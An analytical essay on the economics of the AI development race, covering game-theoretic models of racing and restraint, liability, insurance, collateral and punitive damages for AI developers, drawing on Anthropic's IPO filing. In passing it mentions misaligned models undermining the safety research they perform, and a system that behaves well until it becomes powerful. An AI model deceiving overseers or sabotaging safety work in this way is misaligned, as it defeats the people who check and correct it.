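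This reasoning can be correct. If one developer's system really is 80 percent likely to be safe and the other's only 70 percent, and one of them is certain to deploy, the first developer should lead. But both developers can believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right. This doubt applies to Anthropic's argument that a pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, since its rivals could make the same argument about Anthropic.

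The formula also applies to a developer that thinks its rival is safer. If it thinks the rival is 90 percent likely to deploy safely and puts its own chance at 80 percent, it should lead only for a prize above 137.5. An independent comparison of developers' safety could therefore slow a race if the less safe developer believed it.

### If the rival might hold back

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once and just as unsafely. A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that if one player holds back, the other deploys with probability r, and otherwise neither deploys and both get zero. The race then starts at

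(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (r) | Race starts at, if D = 1,000 | Race starts at, if D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only in the first row. The last row matches Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first survives. Tan argues that deterrence works in that standoff but fails for AGI, and the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* draws the same contrast for general readers. But the contrast depends on a developer being sure that its rival will deploy.

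Waiting can also make the rival's deployment safer. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, but Tan compares leader and follower at a single moment. If the rival used the extra time to raise its chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent, the follower's expected loss would fall from 200 to 100. Leading would then be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 137.5.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating while the other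 country holds back is worthwhile only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint is also stable. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.25 for x, the left side is 20, and each country's payoffs are:

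| What this country and its rival do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | −10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 10 |

At the higher cost, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since 60 is better than 30. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate at either cost. Both countries will bear c whether or not it accelerates, so c cancels, as D does in Tan's model.

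Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default. This claim about how rivals behave needs evidence from outside the model. It also has to be held very confidently, because in the example a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 20/c. That threshold falls as the catastrophe gets worse, from 40 percent when c is 50 to 2 percent when c is 1,000.

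### Rivals who can respond to each other

Developers can adjust their speed as a race unfolds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. A leader that slows down therefore reduces the danger immediately, at least until the other firm catches up.

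The outcome depends on how high the disaster rate would be in an all-out race. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing all the time is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between these cutoffs, the firms may either keep a safe pace or race all the time. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

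Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and so makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a reason to want better research tools. But g is the speed of safety research relative to AI development, so a tool that doubled both speeds would leave g unchanged.

The firms in this model care only about their profits, so a danger too small to restrain them could still be far too large for everyone else. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks an understanding to hold back gains a longer lead if it can build a system internally before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of danger, restraint may survive only if the delay before others notice is short.

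The temptation to race also depends on the size of the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Under that assumption, countries that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. A country well ahead may pause on its own because it could still win, but a country that is behind and fears catastrophe less may then try to overtake it.

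These models have different implications for how a serious but survivable AI accident would affect the race. Tan expects such an accident to have little effect unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, and it could even speed up developers who think they are safer than their rivals. In the other models, a greater fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier. Developers' public support for slowing down together does not show which models are right, since players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a binding agreement.

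### Why a racer should still do safety research

Even if Tan is right about the decision to deploy, D does not cancel when a developer decides how well to prepare. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, the leader expects −130. If more research raised its chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent, it would expect 90 − 100 − 10, or −20. The research is worth 110 to the leader itself, and 100 of that comes from the lower risk of catastrophe.

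The research might take so long that the rival deploys first, in which case the developer's expected payoff would be −200. Doing the research is still the better choice unless the chance of losing the lead this way is above 61 percent. If the rival's system is only 70 percent likely to be safe, that limit falls to 39 percent. A larger D raises both limits.

Developers would die in the catastrophe too, which is a good reason to expect them to do safety research and doesn't explain well why they would put it off. A developer that puts it off may expect a better tool, may care too little about other people's losses, or may think that even a short delay would lose the race. The race also makes waiting for a better tool riskier, because the rival partly controls the deadline, and even a very good tool is useless if it arrives a month after the rival deploys.

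### Collateral posted before deployment

Tan proposes to break the cancellation by making the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment. If the liability is P, the race starts at

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

The starting point reaches 512.5, the best level for the two players together, when the liability P is 2D, or 2,000. A liability of 1,000 would raise it only to 262.5. Normally, a developer that already bears its own loss would need to pay only D, the harm to the other player. In the race, however, the developer's own loss has cancelled out, so the liability has to replace that as well. If people outside the race could also be harmed, the liability would have to include their losses too.

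No court could collect this money after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan therefore wants the developer to post it before deployment, either in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs.

The paper is inconsistent about when the developer would lose the collateral. In the text, any deployment without an independent safety certificate forfeits it, even if nothing goes wrong. But the equation multiplies P by 1 − π, so the developer pays only if the deployment fails. The difference is large because a certain loss of 400, which is the expected loss to the two players, would deter the developer as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 2,000.

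Under the rule in the text, a certified developer keeps its collateral, so a lenient certificate would bring back the original race. With a prize of 100, deployment benefits the two players together only if it is at least about 96 percent likely to be safe. The certifier would have to distinguish a system that is 96 percent likely to be safe from one that is 80 percent likely to be safe, which nobody can do reliably for the most advanced systems.

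Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and suggests using the rule for disasters that people would survive. Smaller sums would still help a little. In the example, collateral of 100, forfeited on failure, would raise the starting point from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan also argues that deterring smaller disasters would make the largest ones less likely, because the same misalignment causes both. This is plausible for some failures, but a developer could fix only the faults that certifiers test for.

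The financial instruments are not ready either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that catastrophe bonds for AI have not formed because nobody has agreed on a measurable event that would trigger payment. A missing certificate would be a clear trigger, but someone would still have to set the standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that these bonds are expensive because investors put up the full amount in advance, and that they cannot replace standards and audits. There is also the question of who would hold the money. A government could demand it from companies within its borders, but no authority could demand it from both the United States and China. (Ordinary liability and insurance, which pay after the harm, raise separate problems.)

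Sharing the prize would reduce the fear of coming second without anyone having to post a fortune. In Tan's model, the follower would need a share of

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is 49 percent here. One way to arrange this is a "windfall clause", under which the winner agrees in advance to distribute some of its gains. But the winner would have the least reason to honour that agreement just when it fell due, and a country that had gained overwhelming power from AGI would be hard to sue.

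### Moral hazard, externality or coordination failure

The race in Tan's model does not involve moral hazard in the strict sense, because nobody has insured the players and neither relies on the other to be careful. Hope of a government rescue could introduce some moral hazard, but the race would continue without that hope.

The harm that a leader may do to its rival and to everyone else is an externality. The rush to deploy for fear that the rival will do so first is a coordination failure, an outcome that all the players would avoid if they could act together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each problem contributes in a scenario with three competing labs. Each lab adds some danger of its own, so the danger does not cancel out as it does in Tan's model. Each lab counts only its own third of the industry's loss.

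| What drives the labs | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The contest for the prize and the externality | 75% |
| The contest alone | 33% |
| The externality alone | 12% |
| Neither, because one rule sets the pace for every lab | 6% |

Each makes the other worse, so the share of avoidable risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of that risk, but only 44 percent if the initial probability is 25 percent. These figures are illustrative, not measured, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research.

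If the problem is moral hazard, a government should be suspicious when a protected developer postpones safety research. Charging the developer for the harm to others would suit an externality better, because it would give the developer its own reason to do the research now and deploy later.

A developer caught in a coordination failure may sincerely want to deploy later but correctly believe that it would achieve little by waiting alone. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. The remedy is a limit that binds every lab, with enough monitoring for each to verify that the others comply.

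None of this justifies putting off safety research. In Gan's scenario, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe to 54 percent, even though the labs respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 percent.

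## Liability and insurance for AI developers: who would pay

Tan proposes that developers put up collateral before they deploy a system. Under ordinary liability, they pay only after a disaster, and only if victims survive to sue. The more of the harm a developer expects to pay for, the stronger its financial reason to do its safety work on time.

Suppose an AI system shuts down part of an electricity grid for several weeks and does $100 billion of direct damage. A court orders the developer to pay for $60 billion of this, because victims cannot prove the rest or the law does not compensate them for it. The government then covers half of whatever the developer and its insurers have not paid. With these invented figures, the bill divides as follows:

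| Who pays (billions of dollars) | Developer with $20 billion and no insurance | Same developer with $20 billion of insurance | Developer with $130 billion and no insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Insurers | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Government | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Victims | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Insurance helps the victims and the government in this example, but the developer loses $20 billion with or without it. Insurance will make the developer more careful only if the insurer charges careless customers more or refuses to cover them.

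### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of injurers who cannot pay in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Take a precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 3 to 1 percent. Its value to society, in billions, is

(0.03 − 0.01) × 100 = 2

so somebody should pay for it. But a firm with assets of $20 billion cannot lose more than that, and to the firm the precaution is worth only

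(0.03 − 0.01) × 20 = 0.4

The firm therefore saves its $1 billion. It would need assets of more than $50 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

Such a firm is also too willing to do dangerous things. If a product would earn $1 billion and add a 3 percent chance of the harm, the expected loss to society is $3 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $0.6 billion, so it launches the product. The firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for the whole $100 billion would be $3 billion, and $2.4 billion of that would cover losses that the firm could otherwise leave to its victims.

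### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout, whose employer sells insurance for AI systems, asked whether the leading developers were judgment-proof in mid-2025. A developer counted as judgment-proof if it could not survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout chose this figure because it is roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

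Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Imbue, Mistral, Cohere and Scale AI would probably have gone bankrupt. Their main assets were software and skilled staff, which are hard to turn into money for victims, and California law lets the staff leave for a competitor. Anthropic was in a similar position, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, but Trout thought it was the startup most likely to survive by raising more money. OpenAI probably lacked the cash too, and its investors might have put in more money or tried to sell. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it.

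Eighteen months later, Anthropic passes this test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds from the prospectus the company published before selling shares to the public that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) links to a report of an $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz explains that this loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares as the share price rose, and that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. The November listing brought in more money, but not all of the $81 billion went to the company, because existing shareholders also planned to sell.

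| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion in mid-2025? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Perhaps, by raising money | Yes, from money on hand |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Probably, but it may need new investment |
| xAI | Probably | Probably, as part of SpaceX |
| Mistral, Cohere, Imbue | Probably not | Probably not |

OpenAI is the hardest to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so the company could not pay $20 billion out of earnings. Corporate structure also makes xAI and Google DeepMind harder to judge. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so the company that victims can sue might own much less than its parent group.

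Even Anthropic's $131 billion might not all reach the victims. The company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose a disaster causes $100 billion in damage, Anthropic collapses, and its suppliers claim the full $800 billion for broken contracts. If all the creditors rank equally, the victims get about 15 cents on the dollar. If the suppliers can resell most of the computing power and claim only $80 billion, the victims get 73 cents. Lenders with security over particular assets would be paid before either group.

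The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Shareholders could lose all of that in a disaster, so they have far more at stake than the company's bank balance. That gives them a reason to prevent one, but victims could not collect the lost value as compensation.

But a developer that can pay every claim may still bear little of the total loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurance report that Trout led in 2026, describes a disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage and sets off a slowdown that costs the economy several trillion dollars. Courts rarely compensate businesses that lose sales because of damage to someone else's property. If the total loss were $3 trillion, a developer that paid the full $100 billion would bear about 3 percent of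 it.

### Why large assets are not enough

Trout and Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston, had both argued in earlier work that thin assets were the main problem with developers' incentives. Trout was surprised to conclude that racing and the neglect of safety research seemed to matter more. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition, but Anthropic's filing supports it. Anthropic became rich enough to pass the test, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves, and that it will not slow down alone.

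Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers, so developers already spend heavily on that. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and a startup that must grow rapidly to keep its investors may fail long before the catastrophe would have happened. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures opinion, so it can't establish how much safety research would be enough.

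Rivals can also copy safety research. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and saves each of four developers $0.5 billion in expected losses. It is worth $2 billion to the group, but no developer will pay for it alone, however large its assets. Concern for reputation is also too weak an incentive, because competitors bear part of the damage from an accident. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American plant operators realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and a careless AI developer could likewise ruin its competitors.

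Trout's employer would profit if governments required AI insurance, though it did not pay for the research. Trout plays down the problem of developers having too little money to pay for the harm they cause, which weakens the most familiar argument for requiring insurance, but then recommends insurance to address the other problems too. Whether it can depends on what insurers are willing to cover.

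### What insurers leave out

Most companies' insurance policies still don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, since a general policy might pay for harm caused by AI even though nobody priced that risk. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, and brokers expect existing policies to pay for most small accidents. Insurers have begun to clarify what they cover. In late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

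These policies already largely excluded catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover the grid disaster in the example. Insurers also limit what they pay for any single event. If 50 groups of customers sue over one error and the limit is $5 million per event, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

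Insurers have a sound reason to avoid AI catastrophes, because many customers could suffer losses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, and advises insurers to exclude losses from a failure at a model supplier for now. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why signing up more customers does not help. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim settles at

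q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average claim if one happens and I is the average claim otherwise. If failures were independent, the variance would fall towards zero.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. Its expected payout is $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If the failures would all come from one faulty update that hits every customer, it has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer needs limits, exclusions, other insurers to share the loss, or help from the state.

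Anthropic has told its investors much the same. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and EconoTimes adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. The company says its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

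The filing is also relevant to deferred safety work. Anthropic says its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also warns that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment. Investors who read this before buying shares accept the risk and can demand a lower price, while other people are exposed to the risk without the warning or a discount to compensate them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The omission is not surprising, because a prospectus exists to protect investors, but the suggestion is reasonable. A second prospectus would give the public more information about the company's conduct, although they could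 not respond by refusing to take part, as investors can.

### The state as insurer of last resort

After a large enough disaster, the government pays for much of what private money does not. It might rescue the developer, but it can also help less visibly by sending emergency crews, supporting victims, or giving the company cheap loans and contracts. Each of these lowers the developer's share of the cost unless the government later recovers the money. Trout found that the government seems to have recovered most of its costs from the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, though the companies still relied on its emergency services.

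A developer can count on a rescue only if the government considers it too important to lose. Anthropic has reason to doubt that the government sees it that way. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A disaster could also lead to a public backlash and strict regulation instead of a bailout, as Three Mile Island did. So the expectation of a rescue probably explains little of what AI developers do today.

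The state may have to step in even if it does not care what happens to the developer. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines could not fly and builders could not get loans, so governments shared the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts similar trouble if insurers suddenly withdraw from AI after a disaster. A government that expects to step in could charge developers in advance for the protection they are likely to receive. Trout suggests basing premiums on how risky each developer is, which would act as a tax on risk even for disasters too large for any fund to cover. A flat fee would be much worse. The American oil spill fund, for example, charges the same tax on every barrel, so a company cannot lower its rate by being careful.

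### Laws that widen or limit liability

US lawmakers have sought both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. In the Senate in 2025, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed to treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by the systems could sue the developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis proposed to protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers made when using AI, provided the developers published certain information about their models. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI system acted autonomously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, let the state fine developers but give victims no new right to sue.

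The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its new directive on defective products partly replaces that proposal and covers software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology is too complex for them to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court can presume that it did once they show that this is likely. But the directive covers only individuals, so businesses that lost money in a grid failure could not use it.

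The directive also contains a defence that could reward putting off research. A producer is usually not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This includes everyone's knowledge, not only the producer's, but a handful of companies do much of the research on advanced AI. If they all postpone the research that would reveal a defect, it may remain undiscoverable and the defence may succeed.

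### Deductibles and monitoring

The table uses the firm in Shavell's problem to show what insurance can and cannot correct. The firm has $20 billion, and the precaution costs $1 billion. In this example, insurers charge a fair price, with nothing added for profit or overheads.

| Arrangement | What the firm saves by taking the precaution |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $0.4 billion |
| $100 billion of cover, but the insurer cannot see the precaution | Nothing |
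| The same, with a $20 billion deductible | $0.4 billion |
| $20 billion of cover above the firm's own $20 billion, priced on what the insurer sees | $0.8 billion |
| $100 billion of cover, priced on what the insurer sees | $2 billion |

Only the last arrangement leads the firm to take the precaution. Requiring insurance from a firm that nobody inspects makes things worse, because the firm no longer risks even its own money. A deductible puts that money back at risk, but it cannot exceed what the firm owns, so it cannot do better than having no insurance. Insurance can improve on that only if the insurer monitors the firm, sets the premium based on what it finds, and covers enough of the harm.

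### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout wants governments to require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. The policies would cover a minimum of about $2 billion and could not exclude infrastructure failures or biological and nuclear harm. Developers could not use an insurance company they owned outright, because it would have no more reason to be cautious than the developer. A broad mandate with low coverage limits would do little, since insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves.

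Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, compared with half a percent or less for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and would threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is about 1 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

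The price of insurance alone would barely affect behaviour. In Shavell's example, $2 billion of cover would add $40 million to what the firm saves by taking its $1 billion precaution. If the mandate works, it will be because the mutual inspects its members and pays for research that they would not fund individually. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. They belong to an institute that inspects plants, and their mutual insurer covers only the institute's members and bases premiums partly on the inspection results. Trout considers this an unusually successful example of an industry regulating itself.

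The nuclear mutual works partly because the government can close a plant whose operator ignores the mutual, and no regulator can yet do this to an AI developer. A mutual of five or six developers would also spread losses poorly, especially if they all used similar methods. Its members might prefer low standards. Courts usually judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could reduce its claims by discouraging research that would raise the standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

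### Punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that developers should pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate. If a smaller accident shows that a developer took such a risk, Weil proposes that the court add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened.

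Shavell's firm would leave $80 billion of the harm unpaid if the disaster happened. With a 3 percent chance of disaster, the expected unpaid loss is $2.4 billion. Suppose the same fault has a 30 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first. Punitive damages of $8 billion for that accident ($2.4 billion divided by 0.3) would make the firm pay, on average, for the harm it would otherwise leave unpaid, and the firm could afford them. If the precaution cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 30 to 10 percent, it saves the firm $1.6 billion in expected punitive damages as well as the original $0.4 billion. The total saving of $2 billion equals the precaution's value to society.

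This works well if small and large accidents have the same causes. If the postponed research would have prevented only the large one, for example by detecting a system that behaves well until it is powerful, the chance of the smaller accident stays at 30 percent and the research again saves the firm only $0.4 billion. Existing law is also an obstacle, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages.

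### The nuclear liability law

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into tiers. Each plant's own insurance pays first, up to about $500 million. If that runs out, every operator in the country pays a share, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

The law gets money to victims quickly, with little argument about who was at fault. But it is a weak deterrent, because the operator that caused the accident pays the same second-tier charge per reactor as every other operator. That operator has more to fear from losing its plant or its licence.

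Trout points out that operators set up neither a mutual nor an effective system of inspection until Three Mile Island, four years after Congress added the second tier in 1975. Sharing that tier should at least have given them a reason to watch each other, but they pay into it only after an accident, and the possibility of a future bill did not change their conduct. AI developers who would pay only after a disaster may be just as slow to act.

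### The objection from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the record of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers found it hard to tell which companies were secure, so they set prices mostly by size and industry. They also added exclusions to their policies. After a breach, they often brought in lawyers who helped the customer avoid lawsuits by keeping damaging findings secret. This secrecy made it harder for others to learn from the mistake.

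Trout replies that an insurer does not need exact prices to be useful. Cyber insurers required customers to adopt stronger login checks before covering them, and an AI insurer could set conditions too. Even a crude price would discourage developers from deploying dangerous systems as widely as they do now. A government agency would also struggle to measure the risk, and a mutual insurer could at least borrow engineers from its members. Trout adds that cyber insurers have coped well with large losses. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, claims were only 32 percent of premiums.

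That figure shows that cyber insurance was profitable, but it doesn't show that insurance made customers safer. The reply about crude prices is also weaker for safety research than for deployment. If premiums depend on how much computing power a developer uses, the developer can save money by building less, which may well be worthwhile. But a developer that does its safety research this year pays the same premium as one that puts it off.

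### Charging for the delay itself

A developer that postpones safety research might cause harm years later, and victims would then have to link the harm to the delay. If they must prove carelessness, they need to show that a reasonable developer would have done the research earlier and that it would have prevented the harm. The developer can answer that all its rivals were waiting for the same tool. Courts can find a whole industry careless, as an American court did in 1932 with tugboats that had no working radios. But radios were already for sale, whereas nobody can say with confidence what the postponed research would have found.

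Strict liability removes the argument about carelessness, but victims must still prove which system harmed them, and lawsuits take time. Even a developer that can pay in full expects to bear only

(share of the harm it can afford) × (chance that victims prove their case) × (discount for the delay)

Suppose it can afford everything, victims have a 50 percent chance of success, and payment comes ten years after the harm. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the result is 1 × 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.19. That is almost exactly the cost share of Shavell's firm, which could pay only a fifth of the harm but faced a perfect court. Research that is worth $2 billion to society would save the rich developer $0.39 billion. (Courts sometimes add interest, which would reduce the effect of the delay.)

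An insurer who charges in advance avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose a developer can skip $1 billion of research this year because a new tool might do the same job for free. The tool will arrive in time with probability q. If the insurer covers the whole $100 billion and can see that the developer has skipped the research, it charges an extra $2(1 − q) billion. The developer will then wait only if q is above 0.5, which is also the right threshold for society. Without insurance, neither Shavell's firm nor the rich developer facing slow courts would do the research, even if q were zero.

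Nobody sells $100 billion of cover, so an insurer would have to rely on conditions in the policy. It could let a developer put off safety research until a fixed date while waiting for a better tool, and refuse to renew the policy if neither the tool nor the research had appeared by then. The insurer would only have to check that the research was missing, not prove what it would have prevented. If insurance were mandatory, a developer that lost its cover would have to stop operating.

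Insurers may not impose such conditions without pressure. A policy usually lasts a year, and research on systems that are three years away does not reduce this year's claims. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative research that has no bearing on their customers' existing products. If the insurer is a mutual, the developers who want to wait also own it, so a regulator would probably have to set the date.
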